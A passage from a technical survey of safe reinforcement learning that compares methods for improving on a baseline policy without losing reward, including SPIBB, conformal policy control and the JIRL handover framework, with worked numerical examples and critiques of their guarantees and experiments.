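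Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee for every episode to linear Markov decision processes in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. They limit the expected total of a second signal alongside the reward. If that signal is the reward, their limit is the same as StepMix's. Their algorithm needs a policy that meets the limit with some slack ξ, such as the baseline. When it is too uncertain about this policy's safety, it plays the policy to collect more data. Otherwise, it looks for the most promising policy that meets the limit even under pessimistic estimates. In a simpler bandit version, they prove that the number of times the algorithm falls back on the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

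The main term of the regret bound is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, and the computing time does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same setting needed computing time of order K^H and still allowed some violations. But the new bound is much weaker than StepMix's for small problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 10 features, H = 10 steps per episode and a slack of ξ = 1, it becomes smaller than the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes.

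Methods that use neural networks to model continuous states have progressed to tests on physical hardware. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, but its guarantee limits a separate safety cost and allows the reward to fall below the baseline's.

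## Can a new policy be checked against the baseline before it is used?

The learners described so far control the system while they learn, so they sometimes take bad actions. The system's owner can avoid this by leaving the baseline in control, training a replacement on the baseline's records, and switching only if the records show that the replacement is probably no worse. Researchers call this *safe policy improvement*. Collecting the data causes no regret relative to the baseline, so all the risk lies in the decision to switch. A wrong decision can do lasting harm. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where a bad policy may run for years before anyone can measure its results.

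### Reweighting recorded episodes

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the owner set a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The chance that their algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. To evaluate a candidate policy without running it, they use importance sampling, as COPTIMIST does. A recorded episode with total reward R counts as

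R × (p₁/b₁) × (p₂/b₂) × … × (p_T/b_T),

where p and b are the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline give to the action taken at each step. The average over episodes is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, but it can vary enormously.

Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions, while the candidate always takes the first. Episodes last ten steps, and the candidate would earn 0.9 per episode. On average, one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the candidate's choices. Each matching episode counts as 0.9 × 1,024, or about 922, and all others count as zero. With 500 recorded episodes, there is a 61% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is 1.84, even if no policy can earn more than 1. The owner needs about 330,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to 0.05, or about 340 million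 if episodes last 20 steps.

The safest of Thomas and colleagues' tests limits the effect of very large weighted rewards by capping each one at some value c. Rewards cannot be negative here, so capping can only lower the estimate, and a lower bound remains valid. The test then subtracts two penalties from the estimate, one for the spread of the capped values and one proportional to c. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the second penalty is 0.086 for c = 10 and 8.8 for c = 1,024. In the coin example, the candidate fails with either a low or a high cap, because a low cap discards nearly all the evidence for it and a high cap makes the penalty larger than any possible reward. The method works better when the candidate is fairly close to the baseline.

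Testing several candidate policies on the same data can raise the risk of accepting a bad one. If the algorithm tests two, each with error probability δ, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one can reach 2δ. With thousands of policies, some will pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, they keep the baseline.

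On the MountainCar task, this test found an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when the search considered only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. A version based on the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, needed as few as 50 episodes, but its error rate can exceed the allowed rate δ. On each of three tasks, including one based on advertising data from a large company, every version accepted a bad policy in at most 0.6% of cases, although δ allowed 5%. The guarantee is relative to a minimum performance set by the owner, which in these experiments was an estimate of the baseline's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass.

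Splitting the data between choosing a policy and testing it leaves less for each. *SNPL* (2025) avoids the split by adding random noise to each policy's estimated lower bound before deciding which policies to keep. The noise limits how much the selection can depend on chance patterns in the data, and the method corrects the bounds for the dependence that remains. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline.

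### The worst case over plausible models

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a whole policy, even if the policy is clearly better in some states and doubtful only in others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wanted to change the baseline only where the data support a change. They use the data to build a set of plausible models of the environment, then look for the policy π that maximises

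the smallest value, over all plausible models, of (π's performance − the baseline's performance).

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in the set, the best policy is no worse than the baseline.

The formula compares the two policies within the *same* model. In an example from the paper, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state. In a poorly understood state, both policies take the same action, which may earn 10 or −10. The baseline therefore earns 10 or −10 in total, and the new policy earns 11 or −9. A standard test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, 10, and rejects the new policy. The baseline would fail this test even against itself. Within each model, however, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline, so it is certain to be an improvement.

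Now suppose the new policy also changes the action in the poorly understood state. The new action there might earn anything from −5 to 25, regardless of what the old action earns. It looks better on average, but in the worst model it earns 15 less than the old action, and the guaranteed gain drops from 1 to −14. The best solution keeps the baseline's action in that state and changes the action only in the other state.

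The best solution may also need to randomise. In another of the paper's examples, one change gains 1 in the first plausible model and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's actions, since the baseline has usually supplied plenty of data on them. In a simulated battery-trading task, this algorithm gave the best results in most cases, though these were averages over only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that if a randomised baseline takes every action some of the time, the assumption treats the whole model as exact. Restoring the guarantee requires a further test,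 and in their experiments the policies always failed it.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the baseline in some states and the new policy in the rest. The combined policy must then pass a test on a separate part of the data. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method wrongly accepted a policy at most 5% of the time, as intended.

### SPIBB

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), replaces the search over models with a count of how often each action appears in the data for each state. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the baseline. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. A variant can also take rarely seen actions less often than the baseline, but never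 more often.

With N = 10, this is how the rules might work in one state:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times seen | Estimated value | Ordinary learner | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The ordinary learner stakes everything on seven observations of action 3. SPIBB moves to action 2, for which it has 40.

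The guarantee states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance falls below the baseline's by no more than

(4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − G.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible total reward, and G is the estimated gain over the baseline. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A larger N makes the guarantee stronger but leaves more of the baseline policy unchanged.

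The bound is too loose to be useful at the values of N that work in practice. One of the paper's tests uses a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum total reward of 1. For N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 181, so the theorem allows a loss far greater than is possible. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each action in each state where the policy changes. The main evidence for SPIBB is therefore experimental.

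The evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each environment and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average but quite often learned a disastrous policy, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, and it did better than the proven version in most tests, although it has no safety guarantee.

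When the baseline was poor and the dataset was small, SPIBB was too cautious, and an ordinary learner did better. SPIBB also worked in a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, where the count included observations from nearby states. In that task, an ordinary deep learner did worse than the baseline on average, while SPIBB improved average performance and, with N of at least 8, performance in the worst 10% of runs.

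Later work aims to make better use of the same data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxes SPIBB's strict cut-off, which improved both safety and average performance at N = 10. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships within the environment to reduce the data needed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, which uses the dataset and a list of unsafe states to remove actions that it cannot show to be safe. The shield improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce.

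### Actions the baseline never takes

If a traffic-signal plan always gives a certain queue 30 seconds of green, its records contain no evidence about how 40 seconds would perform. No recorded episode matches a candidate policy that uses the longer phase, so importance sampling estimates the candidate's reward as zero and it fails the check. Petrik and colleagues' method treats any outcome of the untried action as plausible, including the worst. SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for the action, which is zero. If the baseline is deterministic and all the data came from it, SPIBB returns the baseline.

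More data from the same policy will not help. The owner needs a baseline with coverage, as in the bandit problems above, or records from another source. Petrik and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline, but they used a uniformly random policy to gather the data for their grid experiment. Running such a policy on a live system could cause the losses the owner wants to avoid.

### Repeating the process

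When the baseline does randomise, an owner can alternate between collecting data and improving the policy. Thomas and colleagues' Daedalus algorithm collects a batch of episodes with the most promising policy that has passed the test, then looks for a better candidate and tests it. Each new policy produces data that are more relevant to the next one, so the importance weights are smaller and the bounds tighter. On MountainCar, 200 episodes collected this way led to a score between 0.7 and 0.86 with the two less strict tests, compared with about 0.6 from a single batch of 200.

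The error probability δ applies to each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, the owner must set δ to 0.0025, which makes each test harder to pass.

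Daedalus also compares each candidate with a fixed minimum, normally the original baseline's performance. A later policy can therefore be worse than the one it replaces and still satisfy the guarantee, unless the owner raises the minimum. The version in the experiments reused old test data in later rounds. This makes better use of the data, but once the policy has changed, the data used to test a new candidate have also influenced the choice of that candidate, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

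In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) study repeated policy improvement with neural networks in a live environment. They prove that performance rises steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy, and they link this result to how well a learned model predicts rewards and next states. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard method.

### Conformal Policy Control

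If a new policy is too risky, a test can only reject it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from a safe policy to calculate how far the new policy may depart from it. The method limits a *loss* that is separate from the reward, such as 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. The safe policy's expected loss must be below a chosen limit, but the new policy can come from any training method.

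The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the reference policy's probability, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Only the third action causes a loss.

| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (loss of 1) |
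|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 or less | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 12 or more | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the limit is 0.2, β = 2 is the best choice. But the owner doesn't know which actions cause losses and has to estimate the risk from records. For each β, the method reweights the recorded losses to reflect how often the capped policy would take those actions. It then adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest weight the next action could have. If the weighted average is within the limit, that β passes.

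The imaginary record makes the test stricter as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose there are 99 real records, each with a weight of 1, and the limit is 0.05. If the imaginary record also has a weight of 1, the test allows four violations among the real records, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. If its weight is 5, the test allows none. If its weight is 6, the policy fails even when the real records contain no violations.

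The method starts with a small β and increases it until the test first fails. Testing every β and taking the largest that passed would tend to select one whose risk the data happened to underestimate. To act, the system can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the cap, drawing again after each rejection. For β = 2 in the table, it accepts half of all draws, so the added safety requires extra computation but no retraining.

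For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit q, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

q + max(q, 1 − q) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. The theorem holds for any number of records and does not require a correct model of the environment. If q = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.28, so the method guarantees the chosen limit only approximately unless β is very stable.

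The guarantee holds only on average, over situations and possible sets of records, so it does not limit the risk for a particular patient or question. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. Finding the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover. The guarantee does not ensure that the *reward* stays above the reference policy's. As with SPIBB, the new policy cannot take an action that the reference policy never takes, because that action's probability would be a multiple of zero.

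The paper's question-answering test used a related method from the same paper to choose a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. It did not adjust a policy. The share of false claims among the remaining claims was at or below every target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

The biomolecular test did adjust a policy, but on artificial problems that imitate the search for useful molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were infeasible because they broke hidden rules. Without the cap, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. With the cap, the owner could control this rate directly, and limits above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. A limit of 0.6 is reasonable when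 a bad proposal only wastes one simulated evaluation, but not when it harms someone. In a third test, on choosing training data for prediction models, the method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction errors fell.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

Importance sampling requires the probability that each policy would produce a recorded action. Companies that use a language model over the internet often see only its answers, not their probabilities. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need these probabilities to evaluate *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. The baseline is N = 1, a single answer. A larger N can help, but it can also favour answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. In one test on school mathematics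 problems, the average score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell.

If an answer outscores a fraction F of the model's answers to the same question, and there are no ties, best-of-N is N × F^(N−1) times as likely as the baseline to return it. For N = 8 and F = 0.9, the factor is about 3.8. The company can estimate F by generating and scoring more answers, without knowing any answer's probability. Unlike an ordinary importance weight, the factor cannot exceed N, however long the answer is. Large values of N are still hard to evaluate. In a synthetic test, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide for N = 8 and 0.46 wide for N = 256.

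Schweisthal and colleagues compute a lower bound on the gain over the baseline for each candidate N, adjusting the bounds to account for choosing among them. They pick the N with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise keep N = 1. In tests with the model Qwen3.5-4B and a weak scoring program, this rule reduced accuracy less often than picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy. Always using N = 256 did much worse than either. The guarantee against doing worse than the baseline is only asymptotic, so with a limited number of records the true error rate may exceed the one the company chose.

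## How does imitation followed by gradual handover of control work?

The records of a deterministic baseline contain no evidence about other actions, so a learner must try some of those actions itself to outperform the baseline. In JIRL (joint imitation-reinforcement learning), the framework of Dey and colleagues, the learner tries them on the live system but starts close to the baseline's behavior. At first the baseline controls most steps and the learner imitates it. As the learner's uncertainty about its own actions falls, it takes over more of the steps, until it no longer uses the baseline.

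The baseline can be deterministic or random, and it can be a set of rules or a person. The learner needs neither a model of the environment nor a list of unsafe states. Dey and colleagues list two requirements: the learner must be able to query the baseline at every step for the action it would take, and the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, which means it can learn from actions another policy chose.

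### One step of the algorithm

At each step, JIRL does the following:

1. The baseline proposes an action for the current state.
2. A handover test compares the learning policy with this proposal and decides which of the two acts.
3. The environment responds to the chosen action with a reward r and the next state.
4. The learner trains on this real transition (the state, action, reward and next state), whichever policy chose the action.
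5. If the baseline acted, the learner also draws an action from its own policy and trains on a *fabricated transition*. This copies the real transition, but puts the learner's action in place of the baseline's and lowers the reward.

Training can use any off-policy algorithm with a randomised policy. Dey and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues designed for continuous actions such as steering angles (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018). A network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the policy shifts probability towards the actions with the highest estimates. SAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. It also adds a bonus for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are, so that the policy keeps trying different actions for longer.

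### Training on transitions that never happened

A real baseline transition shows the critic what the baseline's action is worth, but provides no evidence about the action the learner would have taken. The fabricated transition fills this gap with a deliberately poor result. Its reward is

r′ = r − |r| × (1 − exp(−d/σ²)),

where d is the distance between the two actions and σ² sets how closely the learner has to imitate the baseline. For r = 1, σ² = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the penalty is 0.63 and the fabricated reward is 0.37. Both transitions lead to the same next state, so the only difference between them is this penalty. The critic therefore learns to rate the learner's action 0.63 below the baseline's, and the policy moves towards the baseline.

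An earlier method for discrete actions subtracted a constant whenever the two actions differed. With continuous actions, even the slightest difference would then trigger the full penalty, and imitation might never settle on the baseline. Dey and colleagues' penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the actions converge. They describe it as Gaussian, but a Gaussian would use the squared distance, which would give a fabricated reward of 0.90 in the example.

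Because the penalty is multiplied by |r|, it is zero whenever r is zero, however far apart the actions are. In a task that gives no reward until the robot reaches its goal, nearly all the fabricated transitions would give the learner's action the same reward as the baseline's. The penalty, like the conservative constraint, also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 2 to every reward would raise a reward of 1 to 3 and triple the penalty, although the baseline's action would be no better than before.

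In their experiments, Dey and colleagues also applied a fixed penalty of −1 to transitions after which control returned to the baseline, and found that this made learning slightly faster. The penalty discourages unsafe departures from the baseline even when the reward is zero, but it applies only when control switches back to the baseline, not throughout the fallback that follows.

A fabricated transition can also be wrong about the environment. Suppose the baseline slows down before a bend, while the learner would have kept its speed and still made the turn. The fabricated transition puts the car where slowing down would have put it, with a lower reward. The critic then underrates the faster action until the learner has a chance to try it.

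Even after the learner has tried the action, the old fabricated transitions stay in the replay buffer for a while, though a buffer of limited size eventually discards them. Dey and colleagues state that JIRL is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only if the underlying algorithm is, and if it eventually trains only on transitions from the learner's own actions. A learner that keeps falling back on the baseline keeps adding fabricated transitions, so its estimates may stay biased.

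### The handover test

JIRL's test grew out of a rule for pure imitation. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained several neural networks to copy an expert and let them act only when their average action was close to the expert's and they agreed with one another. They reasoned that a state in which the networks disagree is probably unlike those in the expert's data, and may be closer to danger because an expert avoids dangerous states. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still takes this rule as its starting point.

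JIRL combines the conditions in one comparison. At each step, it computes two quantities:

- ρ is the entropy of the learning policy plus the distance between its average action and the baseline's action;
- p is the probability density that the learning policy gives to the baseline's action.

The learner acts if the product of p over the current step and the previous k steps exceeds C times the product of ρ over the same steps. Here k is the smaller of K and the number of steps since control last changed hands. The owner chooses K and C, and a larger C makes the test stricter.

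The following table applies the formula to a single step with C = 1, when the learner's action follows a one-dimensional normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the learner's action | Entropy | Largest distance from the baseline's action at which the learner may act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.88 |

As the learner's choices become less random, it may move further from the baseline, as Dey and colleagues intended. The window K is used because small differences can add up. In a driving task, they saw the learner slowly steer the car off the road even though each action was close to the baseline's. Suppose p/ρ is 0.9 at every step and C is 0.7. The product is 0.9 after one step and 0.73 after three. After four steps it is 0.66, which is below C, so the learner loses control.

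A bad action can also go undetected within the window. If p/ρ is 2 for three steps and 0.1 on the fourth, the product is 0.8 and the learner passes, although the fourth step would fail on its own.

The formula also gives odd results when ρ is negative, as the last row of the table shows. The entropy of a continuous distribution falls below zero when the distribution is narrow enough. A learner with a standard deviation of 0.1 is then allowed to act almost nine standard deviations from the baseline's action, because even a density close to zero exceeds a negative number. If the learner's average action is 0.5 from the baseline's, it passes the test for a single step. It fails over two such steps, because the two negative values of ρ multiply to a positive number, and would pass again over three. Dey and colleagues do not discuss this case, so anyone who implements the published formula needs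 to decide how to handle it.

Even when entropy is positive, it is a questionable substitute for the disagreement between Menda and colleagues' networks. That disagreement is meant to rise in unfamiliar states. Entropy measures how randomly the policy acts, and a single network can act with little randomness in a state absent from its training. SAC's entropy also depends on the size of the bonus for randomness, so changing the bonus can speed up or delay the handover without any change in what the learner has learned.

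JIRL's test for giving the learner control does not use rewards. It checks that the learner's choices are not very random and are close enough to the baseline's, whereas a conservative bandit algorithm gives the learner control when a lower bound on its total reward is high enough. A learner can pass JIRL's test while earning less than the baseline, and the test will not then return control to the baseline.

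When the baseline is a safety driver who intervenes only when necessary, the learner acts the rest of the time, and the driver's interventions replace the test. *RLIF* (2023) trains a learner with such interventions as its only reward signal.

### What the experiments found

Dey and colleagues tested JIRL on five tasks:

- swinging up a simulated pendulum and balancing it;
- landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander);
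- walking with a simulated two-legged robot (Walker-2D);
- following a lane in the driving simulator CARLA;
- following a lane with a JetRacer, a small real car.

The learner in both driving tasks used images from a front camera. Four of the baselines were deterministic rules that Dey and colleagues deliberately made suboptimal. The CARLA baseline was a neural network that imitated an expert human driver.

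They trained JIRL five times on each task, with SAC as the learner, and also trained ordinary SAC with the same settings. JIRL's final policies were at least as good as SAC's, and its baseline regret was lower by factors ranging from 8 on the pendulum to 400 on the JetRacer.

They also compared JIRL with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and PPO. Both methods limit how far each update can move the policy, so a policy that starts as an imitation of the baseline should improve without large drops in performance. The table gives one-sided baseline regret, with JIRL's total split by how much control the learner had. The last column gives the better result of TRPO and PPO for each task.

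| Task | JIRL, learner controls 0–50% | JIRL, 50–100% | JIRL, full control | JIRL, total | TRPO or PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3,071 | 396 | 0 | 3,467 | 37,290 |
| Lunar Lander | 2,044 | 819 | 0 | 2,863 | 60,744 |
| Walker-2D | 10 | 188 | 16,616 | 16,814 | 33,039 |
| CARLA | 13.6 | 178.4 | 0 | 192 | – |
| JetRacer | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.5 | – |

JIRL's regret was lower by a factor of 11 on the pendulum, 21 in Lunar Lander and 2 in Walker-2D. All three differences were statistically significant. The paper gives no TRPO or PPO figures for the driving tasks because neither method reached the baseline's performance there.

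The JetRacer result is the most relevant to an owner of a live system, because the car learned on a real track. The baseline took 13.5 seconds per lap. After 45 minutes of training with very little regret, the learner averaged 9.4 seconds, 30% less. The possible gain depends on the baseline, though, and this one was slower than it needed to be.

In CARLA, neither JIRL nor ordinary SAC beat the strong baseline, so the handover was probably not what prevented JIRL from doing better. Dey and colleagues suggest that a reward for higher speeds would let the learner overtake the human-trained baseline, but this would judge the baseline by a standard it was not trained to meet.

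The Walker-2D result shows what can happen when the test does not use rewards. About 99% of JIRL's regret, 16,616 of 16,814, came after the learner had taken full control. By then the test no longer returned any steps to the baseline, although the learner still earned less reward than the baseline and had not yet reached ordinary SAC's final performance. The handover kept regret low while the baseline shared control, but it ended too soon.

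Dey and colleagues report that a longer window (a higher K) significantly reduced regret in Walker-2D but made learning considerably slower, so they used values of 1 to 3. For the driving tasks they used 5 to 10, because small steering errors accumulate. For the pendulum and the lander, any value from 1 to 5 gave similar regret. Anyone applying the method would have to find a suitable K for each new system, and trial runs on the live system would add regret that the table does not include.

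### Was the comparison fair?

The curves for TRPO and PPO leave out the initial phase in which these methods learn to imitate the baseline, so both look faster than they were. Dey and colleagues say that including this phase would make the time axis about ten times as long. Leaving it out need not affect the methods' regret, because they can learn to imitate from recorded demonstrations while the baseline stays in control. An owner with years of records may also be able to skip most of the wait.

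The choice of learning algorithm is a bigger problem for the comparison. JIRL used SAC, which reuses old transitions, whereas TRPO and PPO need new data for every update. Haarnoja and colleagues give this as one reason SAC needs less experience to learn. JIRL's advantage over TRPO and PPO therefore comes from both the handover and a more efficient learning algorithm.

The pendulum results suggest that TRPO was a weak competitor. JIRL's regret was 3,467, about an eighth of ordinary SAC's, so SAC's must have been around 28,000. TRPO's was 37,290. Dey and colleagues chose TRPO to represent the existing approach to limiting regret, but it had higher regret than ordinary SAC, which makes no attempt to protect the baseline's performance. In their conference abstract, they describe the existing approach as guaranteeing steady improvement, but they note in the paper that TRPO and PPO only approximate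 this.

The one-sided measure also favours JIRL. It counts random shortfalls as regret even when average rewards are equal. A deterministic baseline controls most of JIRL's early steps and adds little randomness, while TRPO and PPO use randomised policies throughout. Dey and colleagues name high variance as a cause of the regret of TRPO and PPO. Because noise affects the methods unequally, the factor of 21 in Lunar Lander does not show how much JIRL reduced the average loss. Some of the regret in Walker-2D may also be noise.

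The regret totals also differ in what they cover. Dey and colleagues stop counting JIRL's regret once its average performance is similar to ordinary SAC's, but they do not state when they stop counting for TRPO and PPO.

The comparison with ordinary SAC is more informative because both methods use the same learner and settings. It shows that JIRL's use of the baseline greatly reduces regret, but not which part of JIRL is responsible. Testing JIRL without fabricated transitions, or with a fixed schedule instead of the handover test, would have helped to answer this. So would testing SAC starting from a policy already trained to imitate the baseline.

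Later work includes closer competitors. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, IBRL, which first learns an imitation policy and then uses it during reinforcement learning to propose actions and improve the critic's estimates. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues hand over control gradually using a test based on the critic. They compare their method with one that adds a learned correction to the baseline's action.

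### Is a bound on the regret impossible?

Dey and colleagues do not bound JIRL's baseline regret, and they argue that no bound is possible without assumptions about the environment. They cite *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) as proof that no regret bound exists for bandits in general. Because a bandit is a Markov decision process with one state, they conclude that no bound can exist for Markov decision processes either.

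A learner that follows the baseline forever is a simple counterexample. Its expected baseline regret is zero in every environment, and only noise can raise its one-sided regret. Such a learner is useless, so the claim would have to be limited to learners that explore.

The cited paper does not support that claim either. Bubeck and colleagues use "bounded regret" to mean regret to the best arm that stays below a constant however long the run. They show that a learner with two arms can achieve this if it knows both the best arm's mean and the gap Δ between the arms. Its regret then stays below Δ + 16/Δ, or about 160 for Δ = 0.1. If the learner knows only the mean or only the gap, it cannot keep regret of order 1/Δ for every run length, and the worst case grows at least logarithmically, although regret that grows logarithmically still has a bound at every horizon.

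One of their lower bounds uses a problem much like the choice between a known baseline and an untried alternative. One arm always pays zero. The other pays either Δ more or Δ less on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation one. After n steps, every learner has regret to the best arm of at least

ln(nΔ²/2) / (4Δ)

in one of the two cases. For Δ = 0.1, this is about 21 after a million steps and 39 after a billion. A learner that always plays the safe arm satisfies the theorem by missing the better arm when there is one, while its *baseline* regret remains zero. So the theorem does not show that baseline regret has to grow.

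For bandits, a useful bound on baseline regret needs only mild assumptions. A bound on regret to the best arm also limits baseline regret. It limits the one-sided version too if one compares mean rewards, because at each step the shortfall from the baseline's mean cannot exceed the shortfall from the best arm's mean. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, show that the learner doesn't have to know the range of possible rewards, as long as the range is finite. With K arms and T steps, their algorithm has regret of order √(KT ln K) times the width of the range. For two arms and a million steps, the explicit bound is about 12,000 times the width, or 1.2% of the largest possible loss. Wu and colleagues showed that a regret bound is also possible under the conservative constraint.

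Bounded rewards are not much to ask in JIRL's case, because Haarnoja and colleagues already assume them in their description of SAC.

A narrower version of the claim does hold. If rewards have no lower limit, a single trial of an untested action can lose any amount of reward, so no fixed limit on the loss holds in every environment. And if an action can leave the system in a state from which the baseline cannot recover, the loss can keep growing for the rest of the run even when each reward is bounded. Theorists who prove bounds for Markov decision processes rule this out by assuming that the system resets or that it can always return to a good state. Four of JIRL's five test tasks are simulations that can reset after each episode, so assuming resets would be reasonable there.

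JIRL's handover test is not linked to lost reward. JIRL keeps no running total of how far the learner has fallen behind the baseline, sets no lower confidence bound on what the learner will earn if it acts, and does not estimate how well the baseline would do after taking back control. The framework would allow a test linked to lost reward, because the owner can replace the handover rule without changing the rest. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that JIRL provides no bound unless one makes specific assumptions about the rule.

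If a task has resets, its rewards are never negative and the baseline earns the same reward in every episode, even a crude rule would guarantee a limit on the loss, however badly the entropy-and-distance test performed. With α = 0.1, the owner could let JIRL share control for one whole episode after nine baseline episodes. Any reward earned in that episode would count towards the next shared one, as in Du and colleagues' GenCB. This rule would slow learning at the start, and Dey and colleagues did not test anything like it.

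## What other rules can decide when the learner takes control?

JIRL gives the learner control when its choices are not very random and its action is close to the baseline's. Other methods base the decision on the critic's estimate of future reward, a schedule, or the performance of the two policies together. Some methods add or average the two policies' actions instead of choosing between them, so both policies influence every step.

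### Switching, adding and blending

Suppose a cart has to travel 16 metres along a track. At each step, the baseline moves it 4 metres towards the target, while the learning policy moves it half of the remaining distance. There are three ways to combine them:

- *Switching* lets one policy act at each step. In this example, the learner acts at step 2 and the baseline at steps 1 and 3.
- *Adding* applies the sum of the two actions.
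- *Blending* applies a weighted average of the two actions, here with equal weights.

| Step | Switching: move | Position | Adding: move | Position | Blending: move | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 4 | +12 | 12 | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | +6 | 10 | +6 | 18 | +4.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | +4 | 14 | −5 | 13 | +3.375 | 13.875 |

Adding the baseline's action to the learning policy's action overshoots because this learning policy can already drive the cart on its own. A method that adds actions has to train the learned part to correct the baseline's action. At position 12, for example, the baseline's move would land exactly on the target, so the best correction is zero.

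Blending has a different weakness. If the baseline steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right by the same angle, either action is safe, but their average drives straight into the obstacle. Switching avoids this because every action comes from one of the two policies, but it can still fail over several steps. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, point out that switching arbitrarily between two policies may not reach a goal that each policy reaches alone. For example, a robot that keeps switching between steering left and steering right may never get past the obstacle.

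### A critic test and a random draw

Bolychev and colleagues use switching. At each step, the learning policy proposes an action and the critic estimates the future reward from taking it. The learner acts if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the estimate exceeds the episode's record by at least a margin ν;
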